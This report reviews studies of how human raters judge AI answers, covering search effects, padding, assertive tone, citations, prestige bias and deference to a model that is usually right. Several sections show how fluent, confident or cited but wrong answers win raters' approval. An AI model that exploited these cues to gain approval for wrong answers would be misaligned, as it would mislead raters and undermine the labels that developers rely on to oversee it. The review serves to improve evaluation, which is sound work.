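GPQA is a set of 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that subject experts wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. In the original GPQA paper (Rein et al., 2024), as reported in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes spent per question. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions where they later recognised their own mistake or a flaw in the question.

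Random guessing would score 25%. If people either find the answer or guess at random, a score of 34% means they found it for only 12% of questions, and a score of 65% means they found it for 53%. On this simple model, expertise more than quadrupled the share of questions that people could answer without guessing. The experts still often erred, so a single expert's verdict would be a poor reference answer for questions this hard.

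Choosing an answer is a different task from judging one. Suppose a rater works out their own answer and approves the model's only if the two match. A rater who chooses correctly 34% of the time will then reject 66% of right answers. They will approve a wrong answer only when they make the same mistake, which happens 22% of the time if their wrong choices are spread evenly over the three wrong options, and 66% of the time if their wrong choices always match the model's. An expert who scores 65% and works the same way will reject 35% of right answers and approve between 12% and 35% of wrong ones. In practice, raters usually see the model's reasoning before reaching a verdict, which could raise or lower either error rate.

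The best-known version of the test, GPQA Diamond, contains 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Selecting questions this way guarantees a large gap between the two groups, so Diamond can't be used to estimate how much expertise helps in general. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, and later models have improved substantially. Models can now answer many questions that non-experts can't answer even with web access.

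For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style medical questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness. The laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's replies more when physicians rated them more accurate.

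Ten lay raters are too few to show how laypeople in general behave. The physicians flagged hallucinations in fewer than 1% of replies, so the study compares how the two groups judge quality and provides little evidence about whether laypeople catch outright errors.

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* reports a larger experiment from the MIT Media Lab, in which 300 participants evaluated medical responses written by a language model or by doctors on an online health platform. Physicians had labelled the model's responses as high or low in accuracy. Participants rated the high-accuracy responses as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' responses, and gave the low-accuracy ones ratings very similar to the doctors'. Participants could therefore distinguish somewhat between accurate and inaccurate AI responses, but a layperson who accepted any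 response that seemed as good as a doctor's would have accepted many of the inaccurate ones.

*But it sounded confident*, a 2026 study of how people use medical advice from chatbots, found the same difference between right and wrong answers. Participants largely agreed with one another about accurate advice, but their reactions to inaccurate advice varied by scenario, from strong scepticism to notable agreement with the chatbot. A layperson's false approval rate in medicine thus seems to depend heavily on which mistake the chatbot makes.

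Expertise made much less difference to the readers of the stem-cell paper. Those who were not medical students found more discrepancies than the students, but the median in both groups was zero. The correlation between a reader's number of publications and the number of discrepancies they found was only 0.13. Anyone with a calculator could have caught the impossible percentage, but few people thought to check it, and most people evidently do not learn to make such checks during a medical career.

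Employers also can't easily identify good error-finders from the general quality of their work. The editors of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* grade every review on a five-point scale. Lippert and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.53 between these grades and reviewers' ability to detect errors planted in a test manuscript, which means the grades account for about 28% of the variation in error detection.

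### When searching helps and when it misleads

Non-experts did badly on GPQA even with full access to the web, so search is a weak substitute for expertise on very hard questions. Searching can also make people worse at judging false claims in news stories.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict was the reference answer. In two experiments, the researchers compared a randomly chosen group who searched online with another group who received no instruction to search. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching.

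| Experiment | When people judged the articles | Comparison | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 48 hours of publication | Two random groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Within 48 hours | Before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3 | 3 to 6 months later | Before and after searching | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
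| 4 | Within 72 hours, COVID-19 articles only | Before and after searching | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
| 5 | Within 72 hours, Google search required | Two random groups | +10.7 points | +15.0 points |

Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. In the first, prompting people to search raised the share of false articles they rated as true by 5.7 points, a relative increase of 19%, which implies a rise from about 30% to about 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false.

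In the fifth experiment, participants agreed to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site among the top ten results, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are search terms for which little credible material exists. Low-quality outlets copy one another's stories and use distinctive phrases that mainstream outlets avoid, so a search for one of these phrases finds the copies.

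Search results depended heavily on the search terms. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned an unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. The gap remained large (57% against 18%) when the researchers excluded the original article from the results. For a false article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable source, while none of those containing "famine" without "engineered" before it did. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline or address.

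People who saw only highly reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe a false article than the control group, so good search results seem to have prevented harm without correcting many mistakes. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment's main result, because people's search terms helped determine which results they saw.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people who watched misleading videos lowered their average credibility rating from 2.2 to 1.9 after searching the internet. They found the videos fairly unconvincing from the start, so many may have searched for a rebuttal and found one. Searching had the opposite effect in Aslett and colleagues' fourth experiment, which also concerned COVID-19, so the topic alone can't explain the difference.

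For raters, the increased belief in true articles matters as much as the increased belief in false ones. In the first experiment, searching raised the share of true articles that people accepted by 7.2 points and the share of false articles by 5.7. If these effects applied to model answers, searching would make the labels more accurate overall as long as fewer than 56% of the answers were wrong. With the second experiment's figures, the limit would be 23%. Most models' answers are wrong less often than that, so a developer could see label accuracy rise when raters start searching, even though they catch fewer errors.

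Search results for a model's mistake may also differ from those for a false news story. If a model invents a court case or a reference, a search will usually find no trace of it, and a rater who treats that absence as a warning will reject the claim. But if the model repeats a popular misconception, a search may find many pages that agree with it. Raters are probably safest searching with a neutral question about the subject, because pasting in the model's own sentence is more likely to turn up pages that share its wording and error.

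People who search successfully can still interpret what they find differently. Schroter and colleagues report that some reviewers in the *BMJ* trial looked up the papers with planted errors and found the published originals. Some assumed that a published paper must be good, while others concluded that somebody had deliberately corrupted it and looked harder for errors.

### Time and difficulty

Spending a long time on a paper does not ensure that reviewers catch most of its errors. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent nearly two hours on a paper and still missed about 70% of the major errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, gives averages of 117 minutes for trained reviewers and 109 for untrained ones. All groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones but found at least as many errors in it, though that paper may have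 been easier.

The readers of the stem-cell paper typically spent 20 minutes on it. Those who spent longer found more discrepancies, but the correlation was only 0.22. Even published researchers who took at least the median time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. None of these studies assigned people different amounts of time at random. Careful people may choose to take longer, so giving a rater more time could help less than the correlation suggests.

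Labelling work is usually much faster. Half of Nahar and colleagues' participants finished the whole survey in under 16 minutes, or less than a minute for each of the 18 answers. Jain and colleagues' raters, who could search the web, took about two and a half minutes per sentence. In one minute, a rater can compare an answer with what they already know but has little time to find and read a good source.

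How hard an error is to spot has a larger measured effect. Cole and colleagues found that 18% of 260 readers noticed the most obvious discrepancy in the stem-cell paper, a difference between the treatment and control groups at the start of the study. None noticed that the figures implied a patient with a negative score on a scale of heart-failure severity, which is impossible. Nahar and colleagues' unwarned participants caught 25.3% of subtle fabrications and 48.4% of conspicuous ones.

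These differences mean that a rater's false approval rate depends on how noticeable the errors are. At the unwarned participants' rates, raters would catch 36.8% of a model's errors if half were subtle and half conspicuous. If developers then eliminated the conspicuous errors, raters would catch only 25.3% of the rest, even though their ability had not changed. A false approval rate measured on an old model's answers may therefore be too low for a newer model whose remaining errors are harder to notice.

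### Which rates apply to raters of model answers

Nahar and colleagues' figures are the most directly applicable to quick verdicts on general-knowledge answers without outside help. For subtle errors, a false approval rate of 46–50% is a reasonable starting estimate. The rate may be higher for current models, because two thirds of the answers in the experiment were false, and raters who see an error only once in 20 or 50 answers have more reason to expect the next answer to be right. The false rejection rate of about 8% could be lower for the same reason.

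For raters who can search, the best overall figure is the 75.1% agreement with fact-checkers that Jain and colleagues measured on sentences from real Gemini answers. The errors in those answers came from ordinary use, whereas Nahar and colleagues had a model fabricate errors. But overall agreement doesn't measure the share of errors that raters caught.

Professional readers with ample time routinely miss errors that are visible on the page, so we shouldn't expect a short task and a general instruction to be careful to produce near-perfect labels. But the *BMJ* reviewers' 30% doesn't imply a 70% false approval rate for raters, because those experts were looking for several methodological flaws in a long paper and could stop early. The 4.7% for the stem-cell paper is even less applicable, because a rater who has found one clear contradiction in an answer doesn't need to list another 38.

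GPQA's 34% applies only to questions that experts designed to be hard to answer by searching, and it measures how well people answer questions, not how well they judge answers. It still suggests that in specialised work, a non-expert's approval may be almost no evidence that an answer is correct. The medical studies suggest the same, but they mostly compare ratings of quality and trust, so they don't provide a usable error rate.

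The size of the search effect that Aslett and colleagues found is specific to news, where publishers compete to fill the search results for a false story. Developers who let raters search should measure false approvals and false rejections separately on a sample with known answers, because searching can lower one while raising the other.

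## How fluency, length and confidence sway the verdict

Raters who can't check an answer's content often judge it by features that usually accompany good work, such as fluent prose, plenty of detail and a confident tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, describe this as a shortcut that saves raters the effort of checking facts. The shortcut works when a writer needs knowledge to produce these features. Someone who knows little about tax law will struggle to write three detailed paragraphs on it, but a language model can write them whether or not it has the law right.

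Bayes' rule shows how much a cue is worth:

odds of being right, given the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

If 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones are detailed, detail doubles the odds that an answer is right. If 90% of both are detailed, detail is not evidence of correctness, and a rater who relies on it will approve most of the wrong answers.

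A rater's general impression of an answer can also affect their verdict on its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers answers that a model had written for a different prompt. An irrelevant answer can still be true, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. But workers marked factual errors in these answers more often. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an opinion of the whole answer and let it influence each judgement.

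### Padding in peer reviews

Earlier studies found that longer peer reviews get better ratings, but longer reviews may also contain more useful comments. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of length alone in a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022. The researchers took one review from each of ten papers and wrote a longer version that added nothing of value, by turning section headings into introductory sentences, repeating the summary, writing out the multiple-choice ratings in words and copying in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

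The 458 evaluators had reviewed other papers for the conference or overseen their reviews. Each received one paper with either the original or the padded review, chosen at random. On a seven-point scale, the originals scored an average of 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. Evaluators also scored four specific criteria on five-point scales.

| Criterion | Increase from padding | Chance that a padded review outscores the original (ties count half) |
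|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (seven-point scale) | 0.56 | 64% |
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 | 71% |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 | 60% |
| Supports its evaluations well | 0.31 | 59% |
| Shows adequate understanding of the paper | 0.25 | 57% |

The coverage score rose most, probably because a full text box looks like a complete review. Some evaluators may have had a defensible reason for the higher score, since the padded reviews did put something in every section. But scores also rose for understanding the paper and for supporting criticisms, and a copied abstract isn't evidence of either.

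The effect was large compared with differences in review quality. Goldberg and colleagues also collected 24,638 ordinary evaluations of reviews and fitted the model that Cortes and Lawrence had used for paper scores. They estimated that the reviews' underlying quality had a variance of 0.581, or a standard deviation of 0.76, so padding raised scores by about three quarters of that standard deviation. The quality estimate may itself include some of the bias, because the model treats any preference that evaluators share, including one for length, as part of a review's quality.

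When two evaluators ranked the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better 28–32% of the time, excluding ties. Random scoring would give 50%, and reviewers of papers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed 25–30% of the time. A shared preference for long reviews would reduce disagreement between evaluators without making their judgements more accurate.

Padding raised scores by 0.39 among the people who oversaw reviews and by 0.58 among ordinary reviewers, but the trial was too small to show whether seniority reduced the effect. The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in a study and that nothing depended on their scores, so they may have read less carefully than usual. They were also judging usefulness, and a rater with a narrow factual question might find it easier to ignore padding.

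### Assertive wording

Hosking and colleagues tested tone on a task closer to correctness labelling. They gave language models hidden instructions to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully labelled 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers where the model refused the request.

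| Instruction to the model | Answers that crowd workers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong | Lowest possible false approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column assumes that every answer the workers marked as wrong really was wrong. On that assumption, they caught 2.2 of every 24.6 wrong answers in the assertive condition, or 9%. If they marked any correct answers as wrong, they caught even fewer. As the models became more assertive, the workers found fewer errors even though the researchers found more.

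The exact rates are uncertain. The 300 answers covered five writing styles, so each rate comes from about 60 answers at most, and 12.5% is only about six errors. The researchers also acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. Tone may not explain the whole difference, because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which would make them easier to check.

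Technical vocabulary had less influence than tone. Workers found factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple language and 4.4% of those written in complex language, but the difference was not significant.

### Longer explanations

A good explanation should help a rater find mistakes, because it exposes the reasoning behind an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and estimated the probability that it was correct. The researchers varied how confident the model sounded and how much it wrote, from a bare answer with a statement of confidence (about 9 words) to a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model).

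Longer explanations, which gave participants up to a hundred more words to examine, made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a participant would rate a random right answer higher than a random wrong one, which would be 0.50 for guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

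The models had useful information that their explanations did not convey. Steyvers and colleagues extracted each model's internal probability that its answer was correct, and these probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.60.

Participants did respond to expressions of doubt, and were less confident when the model wrote "I am not sure" than when it wrote "I am somewhat sure". The researchers therefore kept only the ratings in which the model's wording happened to match its internal probability, to simulate a model that expressed doubt only when that probability was low. In these ratings, participants' confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better than it had with ordinary explanations, so a confident tone can be a good cue if the model uses it selectively. However, the experiment used models as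 old as GPT-3.5, and no one is required to make a newer model's wording match its internal confidence.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how explanations and sources affect people's final answers. The researchers published their design and analysis plan before collecting data from 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. In the table, agreement with Theta counts as approval of its answer.

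| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations led raters to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Overall accuracy still improved by about three points because acceptance of right answers rose more. As with web searches, the accuracy figure alone would not show that raters also accepted more wrong answers.

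The false approval rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. Participants may also have accepted some bare answers because they trusted AI systems in general. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

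Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves by including evidence against the answer. One gave Brazil more than two thirds of South America's population, but listed about 213 million people for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted wrong answers with contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions to questions at random, so the questions with contradictory explanations may also have been easier.

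### Sources on display

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the only addition that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers. When answers had no explanation, adding sources lowered acceptance from 78.2% to 68.2%. But these sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Models often supply citations that don't support their claims, and several studies suggest that readers give answers credit for those citations too.

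In an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults, Li and Aral (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025) showed participants AI-written search results. Reference links increased trust by the same amount even when they were broken or invented. The researchers also highlighted passages in different colours to show how confident the model was. This reduced trust even when the colour indicated high confidence, unlike the verbal statements in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Raters may therefore need warnings in plain words to interpret them correctly.

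Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller trial, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Some saw relevant citations and others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

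Participants usually didn't check the sources. Ding and colleagues' participants checked citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had them, even though hovering over a citation counted as a check. Kim and colleagues' participants opened at least one source in about 26% of cases, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, even participants who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The sources may not account for the whole difference, since more careful people may be more likely to open them.

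Votes from ordinary users show a similar pattern. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two anonymous AI answers to their own questions. An AI system checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in a sample of about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285).

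Other groups of users were more discerning about citations. *SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on answers about scientific literature, found that voters clearly preferred citations that supported the claims attached to them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people penalised answers whose citations in the text didn't match the reference list. Readers can spot that mismatch without opening a source, so raters who see only the answer may catch careless citations but miss a real, correctly formatted reference that doesn't support the claim.

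### How well these cues track correctness

Relying on length or fluency would be reasonable if better answers were longer and more fluent. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They collected 11,055 written answers from 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to legal questions with expert reference answers. AI judges scored each answer for relevance (how directly it addressed the question) and for factual agreement with the reference.

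The correlation between relevance and correctness across individual answers was 0.08. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the more relevant of two randomly chosen answers would also be the more correct one about 53% of the time. Across the 15 models' averages, the correlation was −0.46, but with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.08).

This is partly because almost all the answers were relevant. The models' average relevance scores ranged only from 0.73 to 0.82 out of 1, and a narrow range shrinks correlations, as it did for the grant proposals that Erosheva and colleagues studied. Raters also can't use relevance to pick out wrong answers when nearly every answer is relevant. However, relevance isn't the same as fluency, and the benchmark has no human ratings of style.

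Length was a better guide, with a correlation with correctness of 0.21 across answers and 0.78 across models. By the same calculation, the longer of two random answers would be more correct about 57% of the time. This may overstate the value of length, because answers score higher when they include more of the reference's content, and questions that called for long answers also tended to receive higher scores. A rater with no other information would do slightly better by favouring longer answers, but could not use length to produce accurate labels.

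The legal answers also show that raters can learn little from a citation's appearance. An AI judge checked the laws and other legal provisions that the models cited on a subset of 350 questions. It classified 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real but wrong for the claim, and 1.6% as non-existent. A rater who only confirmed that each provision existed would approve 98.4% of the citations, including those that were wrong for the claim. Human legal experts agreed with the judge in 91% of cases about whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation.

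People can even prefer text that can't be true. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) asked people to rate AI-written explanations of why a system had recommended something. Ratings correlated with word count (0.458). The type of explanation people liked most made claims about the user's preferences and the system's workings that could not be factually correct. People were rating the explanations' general quality, so the result doesn't show that they would have labelled the claims as true.

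### What corrections for style can repair

Researchers who rank models by users' votes often try to remove the effect of style statistically. They usually start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Miroyan and colleagues added differences in style. With length as the only style feature, the formula is

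P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + γ × length difference))

Researchers estimate γ, the effect of answer length on votes, from the votes at the same time as the models' strengths. Miroyan and colleagues found a γ of 0.334 on a normalised scale of length, which means that an answer one unit longer should win about 58% of the time when the two models are equally strong. For simple factual questions, γ was 0.156, which gives a win rate of about 54%. *SciArena* found a γ of 0.141 for its questions about scientific literature. Because γ varies between tasks, a correction estimated on one kind of task may be wrong for another.

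Ranking the models by their estimated strengths then shows roughly how they would compare if their answers were equally long. This makes it harder for a developer to climb a leaderboard by making a model wordier. But the correction relies on correlations, so it can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If better models write longer answers because they know more, as may be true of the legal benchmark, the correction removes some of their real advantage. A trial like Goldberg and colleagues' avoids this problem because the researchers know the extra words are worthless.

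Researchers also have to measure a feature before they can correct for it. Counting words or citations is easy, but correcting for irrelevant citations requires someone to check whether each citation supports its claim, which is much of the work the rater failed to do.

Even after a perfect correction for style, the strengths would still measure preference rather than truth. If nobody noticed an error, the votes contain no information about it. Calibrating against experts can correct an average, but not the individual labels behind it. For example, a developer could use Hosking and colleagues' expert labels to raise the estimated error rate for assertive answers from the crowd's 2.2% to 24.6%. The developer still wouldn't know which of the answers the crowd approved were wrong, and a model trained on the crowd's labels would be rewarded for those errors.

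Improving individual labels requires changing what raters see or do. A developer could rewrite all answers in the same neutral tone and at a similar length before raters see them, which would remove some misleading cues. But rewriting could also remove a model's well-founded expressions of doubt, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people can use these.

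## How prestige and trust in the model sway the verdict

Raters may also judge an answer by its source. A rater who knows that a model is usually right expects its next answer to be right, just as a reviewer expects a paper by a famous researcher to be good. These expectations are often reasonable, so they are harder to dismiss than a preference for long answers.

### One paper under different names

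In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a single finance paper to test how an author's name affects peer review. The paper was by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Google Scholar listed about 54,000 citations of Smith's work and 42 of Inoua's. The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reviews. No draft was online, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

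The main comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author. After agreeing to take part, each received at random a manuscript that showed only Inoua's name, only Smith's name or neither. They knew their reviews would contribute to a study, but not what the study was testing.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
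| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

Reviewers also answered six standard questions about the paper, including whether the data supported the conclusions, which is fairly close to a correctness label. Smith's name raised the ratings on all six questions, and Inoua's lowered them on three, including the one about the data. The effect on recommendations did not vary detectably with the reviewer's own citation count, so experience seems to have done little to reduce the effect.

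Nobody knows whether the paper deserved rejection, but the name affected the error rate either way. If it did, 77.5% of the reviewers who saw Smith's name were wrong not to reject it, compared with 34.7% of those who saw Inoua's. If it deserved revision instead, 22.5% of those who saw Smith's name were wrong to reject it, compared with 65.3% of those who saw Inoua's.

The penalty for being unknown may be smaller in ordinary peer review. In another part of the experiment, the invitation named the author. Researchers who agreed to review a paper by Inoua were more lenient than those who learned his name later, and their verdicts did not differ significantly from verdicts on the anonymous version. Smith still had an advantage when the invitation named him. The experiment used only one paper and an extreme contrast in fame, so the 43-point gap is probably larger than the effect of a typical difference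 in reputation.

Earlier experiments had suggested the same. The Publication Plan's *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (2016) describes a trial in which researchers fabricated a manuscript, attributed it to two prominent surgeons and had 119 reviewers at an orthopaedics journal assess it. Reviewers who could see the names were significantly more favourable. In a 1982 study, Peters and Ceci took twelve published psychology papers, gave them invented authors from obscure institutions, and resubmitted them to the journals that had published them. The journals recognised three as resubmissions and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious methodological flaws. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names. Since independent reviewers often disagree, some of the eight might have failed a second review even under those names.

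A source's reputation doesn't always affect judgements of evidence. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* describes a trial in which readers rated research abstracts from 0 to 100. They rated the strength of evidence only 1.35 points higher when the abstract came from a high-income country rather than a low-income one, and the confidence interval included zero. The difference in relevance ratings was larger, at 4.50 points. A country is a much weaker signal of an author's ability than a Nobel prize, which may be why the effects were so small.

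### Reviewers with and without names at WSDM

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) studied more ordinary differences in prestige. The study randomly divided the reviewers of 500 papers submitted to WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, into two groups. One group could see the authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and the other could not (double-blind review). Most papers received two reviews from each group.

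The researchers used the double-blind reviews to estimate each paper's quality, then estimated how the authors' identities changed the odds that a single-blind reviewer would recommend acceptance. A famous author multiplied the odds by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. For a paper of average quality with none of these advantages, they estimated a 14% chance of a positive recommendation, which a top company's name would raise to 25%.

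Having a female author multiplied the odds by 0.78. This effect was not statistically significant in this experiment, but it was in a meta-analysis that added earlier studies. The two groups of reviewers wrote reviews of almost the same length and gave similar average scores. Names changed which papers reviewers favoured without making reviewers noticeably more generous overall. A developer could miss this kind of bias by comparing only the average approval rates of raters who did and didn't know the source.

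Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that the WSDM method could detect bias where there was none. The method estimated each paper's quality from only two reviewers, whose scores correlated at just 0.38. If papers from top companies really are better on average, a noisy estimate captures only part of their advantage, and the test may attribute the rest to the company's name even if reviewers ignored it. In some simulations without any bias, the test found bias at least half the time, when it should have done so no more than 5% of the time.

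Reviewers at WSDM also chose which papers they wanted to review, and those who could see names tended to prefer papers from top universities and companies. A paper's reviewers in the two groups might therefore have had different interests. Stelmakh and colleagues claim only that the method could not reliably establish the bias, not that there was none. Huber and colleagues avoided both problems in their main comparison, because everyone judged the same paper and nobody knew the author when deciding whether to review it.

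### What hiding the name changes

If names bias reviewers, hiding them should reduce the advantage of famous authors. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 submissions to ICLR, which switched to double-blind review in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell significantly after the switch, but because the study compared different years, other changes at the conference could have contributed.

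Removing a name from a manuscript doesn't always hide the author. In a 1990 trial at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, which Boudreau describes, 27% of the reviewers who received manuscripts without names still identified the authors, often from self-citations. At the *American Economic Review*, the figure was about 46%. Raters may similarly recognise a model from its style. Even if they can't, they usually know that an AI wrote the answer and may have views about how accurate AI systems are.

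The average effect of hiding authors' names on verdicts also varies. The *American Economic Review* accepted 10.6% of papers under double-blind review and 14.1% under single-blind review. Reviewers at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* gave lower scores for methods when they couldn't see the names, but their recommendations did not change. In a 1998 trial at the *BMJ*, hiding the names made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection.

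The researchers in the *BMJ* trial also planted eight errors in a paper to see whether reviewers would notice them. The 221 people who reviewed it found about two errors each on average, whether or not they could see the authors' names. Hiding a source can thus change reviewers' recommendations without helping them find mistakes. The trial used only one paper and did not vary how famous its authors were, so it can't show whether a Nobel laureate's name would have made reviewers overlook more.

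### When deferring to a model is rational

Using a source's record is often sensible. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model is right on 75% of such questions, and a rater working alone is right on 55%. If their errors are independent and they disagree, then

odds that the model is right = (0.75 × 0.45) ÷ (0.25 × 0.55) ≈ 2.5

The model is therefore right in 71% of disagreements, so a rater who wants to give the correct answer should adopt the model's unless they have unusually good evidence about that question. A rater who always deferred would be right 75% of the time.

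If 75% of a model's answers are right, a rater who always defers to it will approve every answer, so their labels will be 75% accurate but won't help the developer find the wrong answers. A rater who ignores the model's record and approves an answer only when it matches their own would produce labels that are 55% accurate. These labels would help a little, because the rater would approve 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones.

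A rational rater needs more evidence to reject an answer from a more accurate model. If the model is right 75% of the time, the rater should reject an answer only when the evidence they have found is more than three times as likely to turn up if the answer is wrong as if it is right. For gpt-5-thinking, whose factual claims were 95.5% correct in OpenAI's test, the threshold is about 21 times. So a rater might find a real reason for doubt, weigh it correctly and still mark the answer as right.

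A developer usually has an estimate of the model's average accuracy and needs the rater's evidence about the individual answer. If the rater has already combined the two into a yes-or-no label, the developer can't separate them. Asking for a probability preserves more of the evidence. A rater who puts an answer at 60%, when the model is right 75% of the time, has found some reason for doubt but would still label the answer "right". Similarly, a journal editor can see that a paper's author has a Nobel prize and doesn't need the reviewer to take account of it as well.

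### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people in almost this situation. In their first study, 192 people recruited on Prolific answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer on their own, then questioned a chatbot and gave a final estimate. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

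The researchers told participants that the chatbot was usually but not always right, and asked them not to search the web. They gave each person four questions, chosen so that the model had answered three correctly when asked directly. The methods section lists the model as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but the introduction to the study lists it as gpt-4-0613.

Participants were right 55% of the time before consulting the model and 71% afterwards, which was still significantly below the 75% they could have achieved by always accepting the model's answer.

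There were only two possible answers, so we can treat a final answer that matched the model's as approval. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per participant, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them. The false approval rate was therefore at most 62.5%, a figure that counts undecided participants as approving. Combined with the overall accuracy, this rate implies that participants accepted about 82% of the model's right answers. The table compares the participants with the two imaginary raters described above.

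| Rater | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Label accuracy | Kappa against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers to the model | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0 |
| Uses only their own judgement, right 55% of the time | 55% | 45% | 55% | 0.08 |
| Participants in the first study | about 82% | up to 62.5% | 71% | about 0.20 |

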